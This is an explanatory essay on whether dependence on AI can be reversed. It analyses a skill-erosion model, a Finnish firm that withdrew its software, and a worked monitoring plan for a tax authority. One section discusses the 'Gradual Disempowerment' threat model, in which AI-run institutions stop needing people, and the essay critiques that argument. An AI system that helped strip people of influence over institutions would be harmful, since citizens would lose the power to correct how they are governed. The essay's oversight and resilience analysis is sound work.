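The second supplier is cheaper and better in an ordinary outage. In a year with a 19-day order, the ministry's own model would keep 7,030 urgent letters from being missed or left unread. If the ministry would pay €1,000 to prevent each of these failures, this is worth about €7 million. The model costs €1.64 million more every year, including €40,000 for the 40 extra letters it misses in ordinary outages, so it pays for itself if such an order comes more often than about once in four years. At €300 per letter, the order would have to come in about three years out of four.

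Nobody can work out that frequency from one order, and that order left nearly all American models running. A ministry using an older Claude model in June would have noticed no change. If the second supplier were in another country and didn't use an American cloud, no single government could stop both, and there would be little reason to pay for the weaker model.

Before choosing, the ministry should see if it can improve the manual process. Suppose it asks family doctors to mark letters they consider urgent, and they mark 1,500 a day, including 450 of the 500 that really are. The nurses can sort all of those and 500 others. They would miss about 47 urgent letters a day, or roughly 900 over 19 days instead of 7,600. The ministry's own model would prevent only about 330 more from being missed, which is worth far less than its extra cost even if an order came every year. The second supplier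 is then the better choice, provided the nurses still know how to sort the letters.

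## Checking whether dependence can still be reversed

People can relearn a skill and a ministry can change its supplier, but both take time, and anyone who waits too long may be unable to go back to working without AI. Some researchers believe that the loss of skill becomes irreversible past a certain point. Competition and politics can also make dependence hard to reverse, even while people still have their skills.

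### A model of irreversible skill loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe skill loss with two equations. The first is for human capability H, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence):

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The first half of the equation describes learning, at a speed set by α. People learn faster if they already have some skill, more slowly as they approach mastery, and only from the tasks they still do themselves. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people who have lost all their skill slowly start learning again. The second half describes forgetting, which depends on the rate β and increases with D.

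The second equation describes how that share changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

People delegate more when the AI's capability (K) exceeds their own and when the average share that other people delegate (D̄) is higher. The parameters γ and δ set how strongly they respond to each. As people delegate, they lose skill, which makes the AI look even better, so they delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps. When K was below 0.80, capability stayed above 0.80. Capability ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 when K was 0.90, and 0.045 when K was 0.95. They put the threshold for K near 0.85, and it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied their assumptions.

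Simulated people lost less capability when they had to practise without AI. With K at 0.90, capability ended at 0.159 with no required practice, 0.305 when people had to do 20% of tasks without AI, and 0.528 when they had to do 40%. The paper describes the 20% result as preserving 92% more capability, which is true relative to 0.159. But people started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than half of their capability. Only the 40% requirement kept them above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience.

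The model also suggests that calculators did little harm because they take over so few mental tasks. Park and colleagues estimate the share at about 1%, and assume 80% for AI in 2030, though both figures are rough guesses.

Park and colleagues calculated K for real systems by dividing an AI model's scores on professional and academic tests by those of human experts. K was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If the threshold were real and the tests measured the right thing, many professions would already be past it. Park and colleagues accept that such tests may overstate what AI can do at work.

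### How well the model holds up

Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model and say no long-term study has tested it. In the equations alone, the state in which people keep all their skill stays stable until K reaches 1. The lower threshold appears only in the simulation, where random variation pushes people out of that state. The threshold probably also depends on the starting capability of 0.8, since people who start with more skill have less reason to delegate.

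The forgetting rates come from weak measurements. Because 38% of airline pilots failed certain simulator tasks, the paper assumes that pilots had lost 38% of their skill, on the further assumption that nearly all of them would have passed before. But a failure rate is a poor measure of lost skill. If the pass mark is 70 and a group's scores slip from around 75 to around 68, most of the group will fail after losing less than a tenth of its skill. The paper also counts the lower exam scores of Turkish pupils who had a chatbot as forgetting, although that trial compared two groups and did not show that anyone had got worse. Each rate is derived from a single observed decline, so the equation was bound to match that decline.

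The larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. But Park and colleagues used internet adoption to represent delegation, and a pupil with internet access may still do all her own mathematics. Nearly all the scores also predate ChatGPT. The pandemic, new curricula and changes in who goes to school could also have affected the scores, and Park and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause.

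The claim that matters most here is that recovery is practically impossible. The paper puts the recovery time from zero at roughly 1/(αε), which is 100/α, or 2,000 units of time with its usual α of 0.05. The first equation gives a much shorter time. If everyone stops using AI, D is zero, and the time to get from no capability to half is

t = [ln(0.51 ÷ 0.50) − ln(0.01)] ÷ 1.01α ≈ 4.6/α

With α at 0.05, that is 92 units, less than half the length of one simulation. In the equation, people learn faster as their skill returns, but the longer estimate applies the very slow starting rate throughout. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which matches the equation if capability starts at 0.01 instead of zero.

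Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their fit to school scores gives an α of 0.013. The paper doesn't state the unit, but if it is per year, which roughly matches the size of the decline in scores, recovering to half capability would take about 350 years. At that rate, a child who knew no mathematics would need almost 400 years to reach the average score of 2003, which children in school reach in about ten. So 0.013 may describe how slowly national averages change, but it can't describe how fast people learn.

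The equations imply that a short ban on the AI would achieve little. People delegate more whenever the AI is better than they are, so if it came back before they had caught up with it, they would start to lose skill again. Relearning is faster when some knowledge has survived. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the paper's recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. Park and colleagues conclude that training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships are worth protecting, which is sensible whether or not the threshold exists.

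### A firm that withdrew its software

In at least one well-described case, an organisation took automation away and found that its staff had lost the skill. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the case, a Finnish company of almost 1,000 people that did accounting for other businesses. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account.

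From 2008 the firm used specialised software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machines. Businesses write off part of the value of these assets each year, and in Finland the amount in the accounts can differ from the amount for tax. The software calculated both, filled in the tax forms and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. It rarely made mistakes. The accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. They also paid little attention in training because they expected the software to handle any new rule.

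In 2015 managers replaced the accountants' software with a general accounting system that lacked its automatic functions, so the accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets. The one colleague whose job was to keep up with the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one accountant told the researchers. The old software had allocated the differences between the two sets of write-offs, and nobody had done so since because nobody had realised the software did it.

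The firm recovered, though one manager called the period "excruciating". It paid consultants from the old software's supplier to trace the errors. The accountants studied the law, compared their figures with old records and analysed the software's forms to see how it had done the calculations. Managers made outside courses compulsory and had the staff write manuals. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

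This evidence is limited. Only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 study had worked with both systems, and one of them had never learned the manual work. The researchers also relied on what people said about their skills instead of testing them. Even so, the case counts against the idea that lost skills can't be regained. It also shows how much the firm depended on outside help, since the supplier still employed people who understood the rules. A director at the firm also knew the rules well, and the old records were still readable. If every accounting firm in Finland had lost the same skill and the supplier had closed, two years would probably not have been enough.

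### Lock-in while people still have their skills

An institution may also not want to reverse its dependence on AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people. States need workers to tax and officials and soldiers who will carry out orders, and companies need staff and customers. If AI does most of this work, people can still vote and choose what to buy, but states and companies have less practical need to keep them healthy, educated and content.

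A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages loses revenue when its people are ill or badly educated. If it raised most of its money from the profits of AI companies instead, it would have less to lose by neglecting its people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Redistributing the profits would help people pay their bills, but it would also make them dependent on the state. Even if every citizen could still do their old work, they might have no power to insist on doing it.

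*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while AI still needed people to work alongside it, institutions would still need people too. There are also counterexamples to the idea that institutions look after people only when they need them. Many countries spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but mostly don't work, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that these protections developed in societies that still depended on human work, and that nobody has seen what happens when that dependence ends.

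This makes the argument hard to test. It is a good reason to watch where a state's revenue comes from and who can overrule its AI systems, but it doesn't show that any country is close to the outcome it describes.

Competition is a more immediate obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control. They add that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, even before it can. The Finnish firm's accounting manager valued the skills his staff had regained, but still favoured automation because, he said, profit margins were so thin.

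Suppose an accounting firm has sales of €10 million and a profit of €300,000, and it would cost €200,000 a year to keep its staff practised at working without AI. If only this firm does so, it must either give up two-thirds of its profit or raise prices by 2% and lose clients to cheaper rivals. If every firm has to do the same, they can all raise prices by about 2%, and clients can't avoid the increase by switching. This is the argument for requiring a minimum amount of practice across a whole profession. Such a requirement works less well when rivals are abroad, and competing states have no common regulator to impose one on them.

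### What to measure, and when to act

A yearly review can show whether dependence is getting harder to reverse. The most direct indicator is how well staff do on tests without AI. The share of staff who have recently done real work without it is easier to collect and usually gives an earlier warning. A reviewer also needs to know how long retraining would take, both for people who once had the skill and for people who never did, and how much money and how many months it would take to leave the supplier.

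How often people overrule the AI is harder to interpret, because a low figure may mean that the AI is rarely wrong or that nobody is checking. The reviewer should measure what share of the AI's mistakes people catch. If the reviewer carefully re-examines 10,000 decisions and finds that the AI got 400 wrong, and staff had correctly overruled it in 100 of those, staff caught a quarter of the mistakes.

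Because skill is hard to measure, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest signs that are easier to check. Managers can look at whether staff know what the system is doing, keep up with the rules of their field and examine the system's output before using it. At the Finnish firm, all three had faded years before anyone noticed a problem.

The organisation should decide before the test which result will make it act and what it will do. After a bad result, people can always find a reason to wait, such as that the test was unusually hard, the year is busy, or a better model is coming. It helps if someone outside the department runs the review and if the response takes effect automatically unless a named person cancels it in writing.

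### A review for a national tax authority

Suppose a tax authority has 2,000 examiners who check business tax returns with AI. (The numbers are invented.) It would need 1,200 examiners who can work without AI to cover the most important returns if AI were unavailable. The law gives it three years to correct a return. If it took more than three years to get back to 1,200 such examiners, it would permanently lose some revenue, so three years is its practical point of no return.

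Training a new examiner takes 18 months, the authority can train 300 at a time, and 10% of skilled examiners leave each year. If the authority had 900 skilled examiners when it lost the AI, it would have about 1,070 after the first course and 1,210 after the second, just in time. If it started with 800, it would have only about 1,140 after the second course. These estimates are somewhat conservative because they leave out anything the other examiners would relearn on the job, as the Finnish accountants did.

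The authority therefore needs at least 900 skilled examiners. It has been losing about 100 a year. It wants six months to try refresher courses and another year to recruit if the courses fail. At the current rate it would lose about 150 examiners in that time, so it sets the trigger at 1,050.

| Indicator | Last year | This year | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners able to work unaided | 1,140 | 1,040 | Below 1,050 | Refresher courses; recruit 300 trainees if a retest is still too low |
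| Examiners who did cases without AI last quarter | 71% | 58% | Below 60% | More practice, counted as working time |
| Time to train a new examiner | 18 months | 18 months | Above 18 months | Recalculate the first trigger |
| Time needed to leave the supplier | 10 months | 14 months | Above 12 months, the supplier's notice period | Trial move of one region's files; no contract extension until it succeeds |
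| AI mistakes that examiners catch | 62% | 60% | Below 50% | Examiners record their own decision first |

The figure of 1,040 comes from testing 400 examiners, of whom 52% passed. The true number could be anywhere from about 950 to 1,130, so the authority may not have crossed the threshold. It should still act, because the refresher is cheap and, if the true number is 950, the authority has only half a year before the number falls to 900.

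The authority could test the rest of its examiners and give 400 of the roughly 960 who fail a month-long refresher course, which would cost €2 million at €5,000 each. If 160 of them then pass, the authority would again have 1,200 examiners who can pass the test. Paying 300 trainees for 18 months would cost €27 million at €60,000 a year each, so recruitment comes second. While either is under way, the authority should not hand any more of the examiners' work to the AI.

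It also has to find out why leaving the supplier now takes 14 months. One cause could be the AI's output. Frimpong warns that risk scores can stay in an organisation's records and keep distorting decisions even after it withdraws the system that produced them. An authority that had copied such scores into millions of taxpayers' files would have to find and remove them before its examiners could make a fresh judgement.

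None of these indicators would detect what worries Kulveit and colleagues. To detect it, the authority could publish the share of revenue that comes from wages and the share of appeals decided by an official with the power to overrule the AI. If the share of appeals decided this way fell, the remedy would be to give more officials that power and the time to use it. If the share of revenue from wages fell sharply, the authority could only report it to parliament, because how to protect citizens' influence is a political decision.

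### The comparison with electricity

One could reasonably ask why anyone should want to reverse dependence on AI. Modern societies can't go back to living without electricity, and few people want to. Hospitals prepare for power cuts by buying generators rather than training surgeons to operate by candlelight. Someone could similarly argue that AI will become another utility, and that the money for practice and tests would do more good if spent on making the supply reliable.

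For many uses this is right. A tax authority that uses AI to read handwritten forms needs a service that works. It could switch to another supplier's product, and a complete failure of the software would be obvious.

People can live with their dependence on electricity because they have prepared for it extensively. Hospitals test their generators, grid operators plan how to restart the network after a total blackout, and in many countries suppliers are legally required to serve their customers. Electricity is also standardised, so a generator can run the same equipment as the grid. A replacement AI model, however, may produce a different decision in the same case.

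The comparison with electricity is weakest where AI makes judgements, because AI can leave behind thousands of wrong decisions that look right, while a power cut only stops the work. The tax authority could reasonably let its staff forget how to type in paper forms and stop testing that skill. It should keep testing whether they can tell an honest mistake from fraud, because getting that wrong can ruin families, as it did in the Netherlands.
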